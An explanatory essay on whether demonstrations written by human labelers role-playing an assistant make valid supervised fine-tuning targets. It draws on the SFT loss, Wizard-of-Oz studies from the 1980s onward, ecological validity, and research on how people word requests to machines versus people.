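# Whether humans role-playing an assistant produce valid targets for assistant behavior

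## What is a role-played demonstration, and what would make it a valid target?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained to answer requests. In part of this training, people write requests along with the answers an assistant ought to give, and the model learns to imitate those answers. When this work began, there was no good assistant to copy from, so the writers had to act one out. Often they made up the user's side of the conversation too, as OpenAI's trainers did for ChatGPT. It is not obvious that answers written this way are the right ones for a model to imitate.

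Suppose a company pays a woman to write training examples at home. She is a labeler, a person who writes or judges replies for training, either for pay or as a volunteer. She is told to write an everyday request and a helpful reply. As the user, she types, "My basil keeps dying even though I water it every day. What am I doing wrong?" Then, as the assistant, she types, "You are probably watering too much. I killed two plants that way before I learned to wait until the top inch of soil is dry. The garden center on Mill Road sells pots that drain well." She has no sick basil now, but she did lose two plants some years ago, and the garden center is around the corner from her.

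Her request and reply together make a demonstration, with the reply written to show how the assistant should answer. The reply alone is the target, the text that training will make the model more likely to produce.

### How the reply gets into the model

The company starts from a pretrained language model, which takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters over a vast amount of text so that what people wrote becomes more probable. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with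 "What is the capital of Germany?"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained model to reproduce example replies to example requests. Developers put each demonstration into a fixed format, with one marker opening the user's turn and another opening the assistant's. The labeler writes the assistant's turn, so the model learns to produce the labeler's words there, and any "I" the labeler wrote now refers to the assistant.

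The quantity that training tries to make small is the loss. Write *x* for the request and *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the written reply. For one demonstration the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to a token in view of the request and the reply so far. In words: at each position, take the probability the model gave to the token the labeler in fact wrote, take its logarithm, add these up and flip the sign. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61. Training nudges the parameters so that the average loss over all the demonstrations goes down. Pretraining uses the same loss at a much larger scale, as the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and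 future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. One difference matters for role-play, though. In SFT, Lambert explains, developers leave the tokens of the request out of the sum, so the model learns to give replies and does not learn to write users' questions.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows how lowering this loss affects each possible next token. The model gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's current probability minus its target probability. SFT sets the target probability to 1 for the token the labeler wrote and to 0 for every other token. Suppose the labeler wrote "killed" after "too much. I", where the model gives "killed" a probability of 0.01 and "would" a probability of 0.30 (as in "I would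 wait until the soil is dry"). The slopes are then −0.99 and +0.30. Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score for "killed" sharply and lowers the score for "would", which makes the continuation that an AI could have said honestly less likely simply because the labeler wrote something else.

The calculation uses only the request, the tokens of the reply and the model's own probabilities. It has no term for whether the plant existed, whether it recovered, or whether the advice was good. If the labeler had written "Water it twice a day", the same calculation would have made that reply more likely. Xie and colleagues describe standard SFT as implicitly assuming that every written token is ideal and uniquely correct.

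That assumption can be relaxed. Xie and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing target with a mixture,

$$Q_t = \gamma_t\,\delta_{y_t} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde{\pi}_t$$

in which δ puts everything on the written token, π̃ spreads probability over plausible alternatives, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how far to trust the writer. In their own method γ is the probability the model already gives to the written token, and the alternatives come from a blend of that model and a second "teacher" model. With the numbers above, "killed" would get a trust of 0.01 and lose most of its pull. But it loses it only because the model happened to find the word unlikely. A false statement that the model already expected would keep nearly all its weight. Trust, in this scheme, measures agreement with what models already predict, so any concern for the person asking still has to come in through the choice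 of replies or of the teacher.

Most assistants also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Developers start with a model that SFT has already taught to answer, collect several replies to the same request, and ask people which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a score. Usually, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores, so a reply two points ahead should win about 88 percent of the time. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward high scores. Lambert writes that SFT teaches a specific reply token by token, while RLHF works on whole replies and teaches what a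 better one looks like and what to avoid. A rater could mark down a reply for the sentence about the two dead plants. But a rater who has no basil is still guessing what would help someone who does, so some of the pretending remains.

### The user's part and the assistant's part

Researchers who study how people talk to computers call a study in which a person takes the machine's place a Wizard-of-Oz study. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, in *Wizard of Oz Studies*, use the term for studies in which subjects believe they are dealing with a computer while a human operator, the wizard, handles the exchange. Others use it more broadly for any study in which a person, secretly or openly, produces the responses of a machine that does not yet exist. According to *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026), the original purpose was to gather data that a developer could use to replace the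 wizard with code, bit by bit. Each replacement was also checked to make sure the new code did not make the whole system perform worse. SFT on a labeler's replies similarly replaces the person, but with a model and all at once, and the loss includes no such check.

A Wizard-of-Oz study has two roles, the user and the system, and people can act either one. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had people act both. Their 179 recruited participants (people asked or paid to act as users with an assigned task) followed written scenarios to play customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecom companies. Eight student workers played the chatbot. Each participant had 12 conversations and received a movie ticket regardless of how the complaints turned out. The basil labeler plays both roles at once, so she is talking to herself.

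It helps to judge the request and the reply separately, because either can be bad while the other is fine. If a real gardener asks about her dying plant in her own words and gets the labeler's reply about Mill Road, the request is genuine but the target is still poor. If a labeler invents an elaborate question that nobody would send and answers it flawlessly, every sentence of the target may be true and useful. Any harm would then come from the request. The model does not learn to imitate the fake user, since the request is left out of the sum, but every probability in the sum depends on the request, *x*, so it determines which situations the model gets practice in. That is presumably why Lambert advises that the best requests resemble the tasks the finished model will face.

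When one person writes both sides, another risk is that knowing the answer will shape the question. In the example, the labeler knew the answer before she wrote the question, and she included the diagnosis in it: "even though I water it every day." A gardener who did not suspect the watering might well have left that out, and the right reply would then have been to ask a question. Dahlbäck and colleagues similarly warn that if instructions tell recruited participants in too much detail what information to seek, the participants may type the researchers' phrasing instead of their own.

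### Valid for what?

Psychologists face a version of this problem in laboratory experiments. A study has external validity if its conclusions hold for other people, tasks and surroundings. Ecological validity is a special case. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) defines it as the degree to which findings generalize to naturally occurring scenarios. *Ecological Validity* (Schmuckler, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives much the same definition and counts the physical setting, the material participants encounter, their responses and the results as parts of the research context. For training data, ecological validity is the degree to which data from an arranged setting hold for naturally occurring use.

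An acoustics paper, *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, divides ecological validity into requirements that are easy to apply to labelers. The participants should represent the people of interest, the conditions should resemble those people's conditions, and the task should prompt similar mental processes. A labeler playing a worried gardener does poorly on all three, because she has no plant to worry about, she is at work, and making up a problem takes different thinking from having one.

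Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, object that researchers criticize experiments for lacking "ecological validity" without saying which definition they have in mind or which part of the world they want to generalize to. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it narrowly for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it signals. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a developmental psychologist, later used it for the extent to which the subjects' surroundings have the properties the investigator supposes they have. On Bronfenbrenner's view, the same laboratory room may be right for studying how children behave in a strange place and wrong for studying how they behave at home. Holleman and colleagues conclude that researchers should always specify the context that interests them.

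Work on AI testing takes a similar view. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in treating validity as a feature of how people interpret or use a score, not of the test itself. The analyst must state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, and claim only what the evidence for those conditions supports. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that a result can support several limited inferences without supporting the chain someone builds from them.

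Both works concern test scores, but their reasoning applies equally to written replies. A role-played reply is valid or invalid only for a particular use. In the customer-service study, Labat and colleagues told their wizards to steer some conversations toward a bad ending, and allowed them to misunderstand the customer, use irony or refuse to cooperate, among other things. Those replies are good data for a system that has to detect and prevent such mistakes, which is one of the uses the researchers had in mind, but they would be terrible SFT targets for a customer-service bot.

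The intended inference from an SFT demonstration is roughly that, because a person wrote it as a good reply, an assistant that gives such replies will serve the people who send such requests. This inference has several steps, which four questions test.

*Does the request reflect a real need?* A real need is a goal the user has apart from the study or the pay, so that the user bears the result of a bad answer. The basil request fails, since no plant of the labeler's would die of bad advice. (Plenty of people do have this problem, so the topic is realistic even though the request is not; what she had to guess at was the wording, and what a real owner would notice or leave out.)

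*Can an AI truthfully say the reply?* The test is whether the labeler's words would still be true if a language model produced them. "I killed two plants that way" was true when the labeler typed it but is false when a model produces it. The advice to let the soil dry still holds.

*Does the reply depend on knowledge and abilities the model has?* Pretraining text almost certainly covers overwatering houseplants, but the labeler wrote the sentence about Mill Road from knowledge of her own neighborhood, and the model has no information about where the user lives. The answer also depends on the system, since an assistant that could see the user's location and search the web might properly recommend a nearby shop.

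*Does training on it produce a better assistant?* De Vries and colleagues include this test in their ideal procedure. Researchers should identify people who would benefit from help with a task, collect conversations between them and a wizard, train a model on those conversations, and have people from the same population judge the result. They find five common ways that existing datasets depart from this procedure. To apply the test to the basil demonstration, a developer would have to train one model with replies of this kind and another with some alternative, then compare them on requests from people who need the answers. The result could differ from the other three verdicts. The basil reply has faults, but it does show a pretrained model that a question calls for an answer, and Lambert notes that later training can make up for some noise in the demonstrations. Conversely, a reply that is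 honest and within the model's knowledge might teach it only what it can already do.

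## Do people speak to a machine as they speak to a person?

The basil labeler wrote her question knowing that she would answer it herself, whereas a gardener who types the same question into ChatGPT knows that a machine will answer. If people word requests differently for machines than for other people, a request written for a person is a poor stand-in for the gardener's, even when the writer has a dying plant.

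Engineers ran into this problem about forty years before ChatGPT. They wanted to build programs that would accept ordinary English, so they needed to know what people would say to one. *Design by simulation* (1997), part of a handbook on spoken-language systems, explains that designers need to know what conversations with a system will be like in order to build it, but no such conversations exist until it is built. Engineers got around this by having a person play the part of the machine.

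### Early simulations

In *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) studied a machine that would display words as a person spoke them. Speech recognition could not yet do this, so they simulated it. Murray, Arnott and colleagues explain the technique in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*. A skilled typist, hidden from the speaker, operates a word processor and acts as the speech recognizer. Gould's group concluded that people could probably compose letters this way at least as well as by the methods they already used. This finding helps show whether the product would be worth building, but not how people would phrase things for a machine that had to understand them.

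Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, needed users' actual phrasing to build CAL, a program that let office workers manage an appointment calendar by typing plain English. Kelley called the method the "OZ paradigm", after the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be a man working a device from behind a screen. Kelley first interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars. Next, people typed to a version of CAL that could not process language, while Kelley supplied its replies from another room. Their messages became the basis for the first working version. Fifteen more participants used that version, and Kelley stepped in unseen wherever it failed, then added the words and constructions it had been unable to handle. Finally, six new participants used the program without help. CAL responded correctly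 to between 86 and 97 percent of their requests, depending on what counts as an error.

The participants included a priest, a symphony conductor and a flight instructor, and they entered their own appointments. They typed things like "show cal Tuesday" and "cancel 7 8 9 10 11 12", which is not how people usually talk to a secretary. They also used surprisingly few different words. The first participant used 55 and the second used 40, of which 22 were new. After ten one-hour sessions the combined vocabulary had nearly stopped growing, and the typical participant contributed only one or two words that no one else used. An earlier study of people solving problems with each other had found little shared vocabulary. Kelley suggested that people may have settled ways of talking about appointments because the subject is familiar, or that people who think they are addressing a machine may "normalize"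 their language and avoid unusual words. Some participants probably also copied CAL's wording, since seven mentioned modeling parts of their messages on it. Kelley had no comparison group that knew a person was answering, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

By 1991 there were enough such studies for Fraser and Gilbert to review the technique in *Simulating speech systems* (1991), where they sorted the simulations into types and listed the variables that can confound them. They also ran an experiment with the comparison that Kelley lacked. In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (1991), they analyzed 100 flight inquiries between people, wrote scenarios based on them, and collected 100 more conversations in which participants used the scenarios to get information from a wizard with an altered voice. They did not tell the participants what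 would answer, and the participants concluded that it was a computer. The two sets of conversations differed significantly, and the simulated ones were generally easier for a computer to analyze. Fraser and Gilbert attribute this to the voice, which they describe as the only significant difference between the conditions, and they advise designers to give such systems a noticeably synthetic voice. However, the second group also worked from scenarios based on the first group's calls, which could have made their language tidier regardless of the voice.

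### Why conversations between people are a poor guide

In 1993, Dahlbäck and colleagues made a general argument for simulation, based on how people adjust their language to the listener. People talk differently to children and to foreigners, and even four-year-olds do this. According to one linguistic theory, people phrase requests indirectly ("I was wondering whether you could...") to avoid imposing and to leave the other person a choice, but a user may feel no such duty toward a database. People also type to a computer, which changes how they present information, and they may not expect it to fill in what they leave unsaid. Conversations between people are therefore unreliable evidence of how users will address a machine. Dahlbäck and colleagues also call the goal of making users forget that they are questioning a machine "misconceived".

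Usage logs, which record what people asked a deployed system and what it answered, are an imperfect alternative because users adapt to the system's limits. If it cannot handle pronouns, people stop using them, and the logs then make pronouns look unnecessary. To learn what people would ask of a better system that does not exist yet, a designer needs a wizard to simulate it.

Dahlbäck and colleagues recognize that the same reasoning applies to wizard simulations. If users adapt to whatever answers them, a simulation records their adaptation to the wizard's idea of a machine. They reply that they never told their wizards to imitate particular limitations, and that they used different wizards for different systems, so one person's habits could not shape all the results. This only partly answers the objection, because a wizard without set limits still presents the user with a particular partner,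 a computer unusually capable for 1993, and people may speak differently to a capable machine of a later decade.

People may write differently to a machine partly because they believe it is one. *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend* (Jönsson and Dahlbäck, 1988) describes a study by Guindon, Shuldberg and Conner in which 32 graduate students typed questions to what they took to be an automatic adviser on a statistics program. In completeness and formality, their messages resembled formal writing and real exchanges with computers more than typed conversation between people. The "system" hardly ever rejected or misunderstood anything, so the students were not reacting to its failures. Guindon's group concluded that prior beliefs about the adviser can determine how people write to it. Jönsson and Dahlbäck note that the published account does not describe how formal the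 adviser's replies were, so the students may have been matching its style.

Typing also affects how people phrase their messages. In another study that Jönsson and Dahlbäck review, Reilly had 26 people type database queries to an expert they knew to be human. Of their messages, 58 percent were ill-formed, mostly because of misspellings, fragments and omitted words, and they almost never typed the short acknowledgments common in spoken conversation. A terse message alone is therefore weak evidence that its writer believed they were addressing a machine.

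Dahlbäck and colleagues built a corpus of 60 typed dialogues to isolate the effect of believing that one is dealing with a computer, holding the rest constant. Participants looked up used cars, looked up holidays in the Greek islands, or looked up and ordered such a holiday. For each task, the researchers told ten people that they were dealing with a computer and ten that they were dealing with a person. They were still analyzing the corpus when they published, however, so their statement that people use different language in the two situations rests mainly on earlier work.

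### Does the participant have to be fooled?

In their review, Fraser and Gilbert objected on ethical grounds to deceiving people about whom they are talking to. Dahlbäck and colleagues answered that the deception is necessary for some purposes. They were interested in differences such as how often people use pronouns and other expressions that refer back to something earlier, which speakers have little conscious control over. "We do not think that subjects can role-play here", they write. A participant who knows that a person is answering can leave out "please" on request, but she cannot deliberately produce the pattern of pronouns she would have used with a computer.

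They borrowed a practice from social psychology: after each session, they explained the deception and the reasons for it, and offered to destroy the transcript. They report good laughs, interesting conversations and no complaints, and suggest that this was because nobody had ended up in an embarrassing position. That seems right for conversations about imaginary holidays. It would be a weaker defense if participants had told the supposed machine something private, because a stranger would have read it before they learned of the deception. Explaining the deception afterwards also doesn't replace consent.

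One possible compromise, as in Fraser and Gilbert's flight experiment, is to say nothing and let callers draw their own conclusion. This avoids an outright lie, but the callers still formed a false belief, which the experiment depended on.

Deceiving people was easy. None of Kelley's participants seriously questioned that a computer was working alone, despite occasional spelling mistakes in its "output", and in the 60-dialogue project only two people voiced suspicions. Kelley did tell participants that an experimenter next door would be monitoring the printout, but in interviews afterwards they said they had forgotten this or that it had not affected them. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that people can tell whether they are talking to a machine or a person.

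### Evidence from working chatbots

Now that chatbots exist, researchers can compare how people speak to a machine and to a person without using a wizard. The cleanest test of the effect of belief comes from a telecommunications company whose website chat combined a chatbot with human employees. The chatbot introduced itself as automated, and when it was not confident of an answer, an employee replied through the same window. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 8,966 customers to different versions of this chat. For some, the greeting added that if the bot did not know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message". Others got no hint of human involvement, though employees stepped in for them too.

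Customers who got no hint averaged 7.12 words per message, and those who saw only the extra line averaged 8.75, about 23 percent more. The share of function words (the pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions that turn keywords into sentences) rose from about 35 to 40 percent. The longer messages were harder for the chatbot to handle, so employees had more to do. In a second, controlled experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues traced the change to impression management, meaning that people who know a human may read their words want to come across well. A neutral wording had the same effect, so the line did not work merely by admitting that the bot had limits. The 2019 chatbot was much simpler than a current assistant and matched messages to prepared answers. But because customers were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the mere prospect of a human reader changes how people write.

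Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made a similar comparison with LLM chatbots. They took users' messages from existing conversations with human agents and with LLM assistants, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher on politeness and formality, 5.3 percent higher on grammar and 1.4 percent higher on variety of vocabulary. Scores for informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ significantly. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to LLM assistants as shorter, though they did not score length. Their data are private, and because they did not assign users at random, people who reached a human agent may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of problem they had.

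*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) also finds bluntness in its classification of the user's tone in 250,000 conversations with AI. It counts 81.5 percent as blunt, meaning bare requests or terse commands with no softening, and 5.6 percent as polite. Those figures include no comparison with conversations between people, but *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people reserve softening phrases for human partners. Dahlbäck and colleagues had expected roughly this of database users.

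Short turns are a less reliable sign. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compares language learners' spoken conversations with AI and with people. The learners said more per turn with the AI (18.0 words against 12.1), but those conversations had a third as many turns (22.2 against 66.5), and the learners said much less overall. People talking to each other trade quick remarks, which is harder with a machine that waits for a complete turn.

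### A finding that seems to disagree

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, concludes that people accommodate LLMs no differently than they would another person. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. Blevins compared these with two English collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

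Blevins measures whether a speaker picks up features of the message just before. Take some feature *t*, such as containing a pronoun. Let *a* be 1 if speaker A's message has the feature, and let *b* be 1 if B's reply has it. B's convergence toward A is

$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(b = 1)$$

The score measures how much more often B uses the feature right after A has used it than in general. A score of zero means A's usage makes no difference.

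ChatGPT's English-speaking users scored 0.035 for following its use of function words, averaged over several classes of these words. In conversations between people, the scores were 0.036 for everyday dialogue and about 0.02 for technical support. For common nouns, the users scored 0.141, against 0.104 to 0.132 between people. ChatGPT followed its users much more closely than they followed it, scoring 0.068 for function words and 0.442 for nouns. This imbalance held in all eight languages. The evidence that people treat humans and LLMs alike is narrower, because both human comparisons are in English. Negative words such as "not" are an exception, since users followed ChatGPT on them (0.081) but people hardly followed each other.

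This result is compatible with Zhang and Yu's because the two studies measure different things. Zhang and Yu compare levels, such as how polite messages are on average. Blevins subtracts the speaker's average and analyzes the remainder. Suppose someone writes "please" in 40 percent of messages to people and 10 percent of messages to a machine, and these rates rise to 44 and 14 percent after a partner's message containing "please". The convergence score is 0.04 in both cases, although this person is normally four times as likely to say "please" to a human. People can use a different register with a machine and still respond to its wording as they would to a person's.

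Other work on current chatbots suggests that such responsiveness depends on the situation. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, put an AI teammate into the group chats of 17 student teams (48 students) for several weeks. In some teams it challenged quick agreement, and in others it encouraged quieter members. Students used more social language with the encouraging version from the first session. *Mind the Style* (2026), by contrast, reports little sign that users took on a chatbot's friendly or direct manner in short conversations with a practical goal. Many requests to assistants are also short and practical, so their tone probably depends more on what the user expects of a machine than on what the machine has just said.

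### Requests written for a colleague

Suppose a company pairs two labelers, one writing as the user and one as the assistant, and both know the arrangement. Fraser and Gilbert's objection no longer applies because nobody is deceived, but the first labeler also doesn't believe she is talking to a machine, which Dahlbäck and colleagues thought necessary. The evidence above suggests that she will tend to write fuller, more courteous sentences than she would to a chatbot. Gnewuch's customers changed their writing because a stranger might read it, and she knows that a colleague will read hers and perhaps that a supervisor will check it. None of these studies tested labelers, though, so the size of the effect on them is a guess.

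The company could tell her to write as she would to a machine. That should reduce greetings and thanks, which she can drop at will. If Dahlbäck and colleagues are right, it will have less effect on habits she does not notice, such as whether she uses a pronoun or repeats the noun.

Zhang and Yu ran one test of whether the mismatch harms the finished model. They trained a model to identify what a user wanted, using 13,000 opening messages to human agents, then tested it on 1,357 messages that people had sent to chatbots. Training instead on terse, blunt rewrites, which were supposed to be closer to the test messages, lowered accuracy by 2.6 percent. Training on elaborately polite rewrites lowered it by 1.8 percent. Combining the originals with both kinds of rewrite raised it by 2.9 percent. Zhang and Yu credit the variety of styles, but the combined set was also about three times as large.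 Rewriting the test messages to resemble those sent to human agents lowered accuracy by 1.9 percent.

These differences are small, and sorting requests into categories is easier than answering them. Still, they suggest that courteous requests are a fairly mild defect in training data, and that making them all curt would be a mistake. The company would do better to include many ways of asking, so that the model also practices on the bare commands most users send.

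People pick up their partner's words, so in a longer conversation the labeler's second and third messages will include some of her colleague's vocabulary, just as a real user's would include some of the model's. This causes a problem if the company later replaces the colleague's replies with better ones, because the labeler's follow-up questions will still be responding to the old wording.

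## How well can a person play a machine?

In such a pair, the labeler who writes the assistant's side has the harder part. She has to act like a program, possibly one that nobody has built yet, while her colleague only has to act like a person who wants something.

According to Fraser and Gilbert's 1991 review, a usable simulation requires that researchers can specify how the future system will behave, that a person can simulate that behavior, and that the result convinces the participant. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) still uses these conditions. Gould's listening typewriter met them easily, since the hidden typist only had to type what the speaker said.

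A general-purpose chat assistant is a much worse candidate for a person to play. Two labelers who both know that one of them is playing the assistant don't need to convince each other of anything. But before such assistants existed, nobody could specify what one would say about, for example, a dying basil plant, except that the reply should help.

### Software that does part of the acting

Dahlbäck and colleagues note that a person playing a computer gives herself away by being more flexible than a computer, typing slowly, and making small spelling mistakes. They therefore wrote a program called ARNE to automate as much of her work as they could.

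If a participant planning a Greek holiday asks about the island of Lefkada, the wizard first clicks "Vänta ..." (Swedish for "Wait ..."), which appears on the participant's screen immediately and makes the machine seem to have reacted. She then selects Lefkada from a menu of resorts. ARNE brings up a general description of the island, or a description of the Hotel Adani if she goes one level deeper and selects it. She can edit the text before sending it. The menus held about 40 pages of prepared text. When a participant booked a trip, the wizard filled in an order form and a program wrote the confirmation.

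For the used-car task, the facts came from a real database, and writing queries by hand would have taken too long. ARNE let the wizard build them from menus of partly written queries and database items. This also prevented misspelled names, which would have made a query fail.

The group rehearsed extensively, running 20 to 40 pilot studies for some applications before they were satisfied with the scenario and the simulation. They considered prepared replies essential because a wizard who improvises is slow, and her replies vary, which makes the results harder to generalize.

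The method worked well for looking things up and placing orders but badly for giving advice. One early simulation recommended wines for a dinner party, and it included a fake system crash and restart for moments when the wizard did not know what to do. In another experiment with a simulated adviser, the wizard had trouble answering similar questions consistently, even when they came from the same user. Longer preparation helped only somewhat. The group also tried using a real program instead, which gave tax advice on real estate transfers, but its rules had gaps, and they could not write a scenario that reliably kept participants away from those gaps.

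Advice is harder to simulate than a factual answer, such as the price of a hotel, because a question like which wine to serve with lamb has many right answers. Much of what people ask chat assistants for is advice. A labeler who is asked the same question about a basil plant twice might sensibly recommend less water on Monday and ask whether the pot has drainage holes on Thursday.

SFT teaches the model this variation along with the advice. Suppose that labelers answer the same request many times, and that 60 percent of their replies start with "Water" and 40 percent with "Check". If *p* is the model's probability for "Water" and the rest goes to "Check", the average loss for the first word is

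$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The model does best by reproducing the labelers' disagreement in the same proportions. With houseplants this does no harm, and some variety may even be welcome. It is worse if the labelers disagree about whether to answer a certain kind of medical question at all, because then chance decides whether a user gets help.

Dahlbäck and colleagues thought it "extremely difficult" to play a system of limited ability consistently. If the machine supposedly can't handle pronouns, a wizard who reads "How much does it cost?" understands the question but has to act as if she doesn't, every time. They suggest passing the participant's messages through a real parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure, and letting the wizard respond only to those it can analyze, so that the limits come from an actual machine.

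### Slow, hurried and inconsistent wizards

In *Supporting the Wizard*, Schlögl, Schneider and colleagues later watched four wizards operate a simulated adviser on broadband contracts. The wizards had 32 prepared replies, ten of which had gaps to fill in. The program moved the screen to the next stage of the conversation and narrowed the list of offers as the customer's wishes became clear. The wizards, even those who already knew the dialogue, still had trouble finding the right reply, and they kept adjusting filters the program had set. Three new wizards tried a second version in which they set the filters by hand, and all three said they preferred this to automatic filtering.

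Another difficulty was that the customer spoke but the system replied in writing, so the wizard could not tell whether a silent customer was still reading. After a long reply, the silence sometimes lasted more than ten seconds, and the wizard would then check on the customer by sending something like "I can't understand you." All four wizards did this. A model trained on those transcripts would learn to claim confusion after its own long answers.

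Schlögl, Doherty and Luz looked at this problem in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies* (2013), a meta-analysis of three studies. The time wizards allowed for reading before they sent the next message varied significantly, both within and between studies. A similar setup with spoken output did not have this inconsistency, perhaps because it is easier to judge how long a sentence takes to say than how long a stranger takes to read it.

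Practice helps with speed more than with consistency. Schlögl's doctoral thesis on the same line of work, *Supporting Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2013), reports that wizards respond faster as they get used to the task but need additional support to become consistent. The gain in speed may not last, since in one series of trials response times fell at first and then rose again as the replies got longer.

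A labeler writing at home avoids the timing problems, since nobody is waiting and pauses don't affect SFT. She can also look things up and correct her spelling. Treating similar cases the same way is still difficult, and probably more so when a company employs dozens of labelers who never see each other's replies.

People who run these studies know about the difficulties. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2015) reports interviews with 20 designers and researchers who had used the method. Nine mentioned delays caused by the wizard, seven mentioned keeping the wizard's behavior consistent, and seven mentioned convincing participants that they were using a machine. Only two mentioned simulating the machine's errors, although a wizard who never misunderstands leaves no examples of how to recover from a misunderstanding. One interviewee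 wanted to give the wizard a single well-defined task and have software add the errors and delays, which resembles the parser idea from Linköping.

### What published studies leave out

Porcheron and colleagues recorded themselves running a study in which 21 people gave spoken commands to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher stood next to the participant and explained the tasks. A second researcher, the wizard, sat in the same room with a laptop and a tablet and seemed to be just observing. When a participant told the robot to "move forward and clean", the wizard chose the prepared sentence "Ok, I will clean [zone] now", typed "forward" into the gap, sent it to a speech synthesizer, and tapped the tablet to start the robot.

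The robot's supposed abilities changed as the study went on. The researchers had not originally listed "move" as a valid command, but when an early participant used it, the wizard decided on the spot to accept it, for that participant and everyone after. The researchers wrote such decisions on sticky notes to stay consistent. Later participants therefore talked to a slightly more capable robot than the first ones did.

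The wizard also slipped in applying the rule that a request to clean without a location should get the reply "where should I clean?" One participant said, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." The wizard was about to send a different reply, had a second or two to reconsider, and answered that the robot did not understand. When the participant tried again and mentioned "another area to clean", the robot asked where. Porcheron and colleagues note that the participant's first sentence could also mean that the participant was about to give step-by-step directions, which the robot was not supposed to be able to follow.

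At another point the robot stopped working properly. The researcher beside the participant remarked that it seemed to be having a problem, and the wizard made it announce, "I have a problem." The participant heard a machine reporting a fault, but the researcher could also tell from the announcement that the wizard had noticed. A demonstration includes only the request and the reply, so training data made from this exchange would leave out the remark that prompted the announcement.

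Porcheron and colleagues point out that researchers who use the method usually describe it only briefly. An earlier review, Riek's *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (2012), covered 54 experiments from the main publications on human-robot interaction between 2001 and 2011. Only 3.7 percent (two experiments) reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4 percent reported training the wizard. About a quarter used the method iteratively, as Kelley had. Some of the other teams may have trained their wizards without mentioning it, but readers of most of these papers can't tell whether an odd response was part of the robot's design or a mistake by its operator.

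Riek also found that researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot say or do in 90.7 percent of the experiments, but limited what the wizard could recognize in only 11 percent. The typical simulated robot could therefore say and do only a few things but understood as well as a person, which seriously misrepresented the robots of that period. This matters less for written demonstrations today, because language models understand ordinary requests well. The more important differences are in what the labeler knows and can do.

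### Wizards with buttons

Limiting what a wizard can say is common, but the wizard may not accept the limits. In *Click or Type* (Janarthanam, Hill and colleagues, 2014), ten people walked through Edinburgh with a phone that gave directions and tourist information, while ten others played the part of the phone from a laboratory. Each wizard could see the tourist's position on a map and had 40 buttons for common phrases, a set of drop-down lists for building instructions, and a box for free typing. The researchers had based the buttons on conversations from two earlier experiments and tested them with 15 pairs of people.

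The wizards typed 58 percent of their messages, used the buttons for 33 percent and used the drop-down lists for 9 percent. They typed "Yes" 45 times although there was a button for it, probably because typing was quicker than finding the button. Some wizards also typed "Excellent" or "Cool" in place of the supplied confirmations, which Janarthanam and colleagues take as a sign that they wanted to sound like themselves. Several made jokes, and one invited the tourist for a drink.

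But a third of the typed messages (308 of 927) were directions that the wizard had improved with a street name or a landmark. For example, instead of using the button for "Keep going straight ahead", the wizard typed "Continue straight onto West Richmond Street", which is clearly better for someone lost in an unfamiliar city. Removing the text box would have eliminated the jokes and the misspellings (3.6 per session on average), but also the most helpful replies in the collection.

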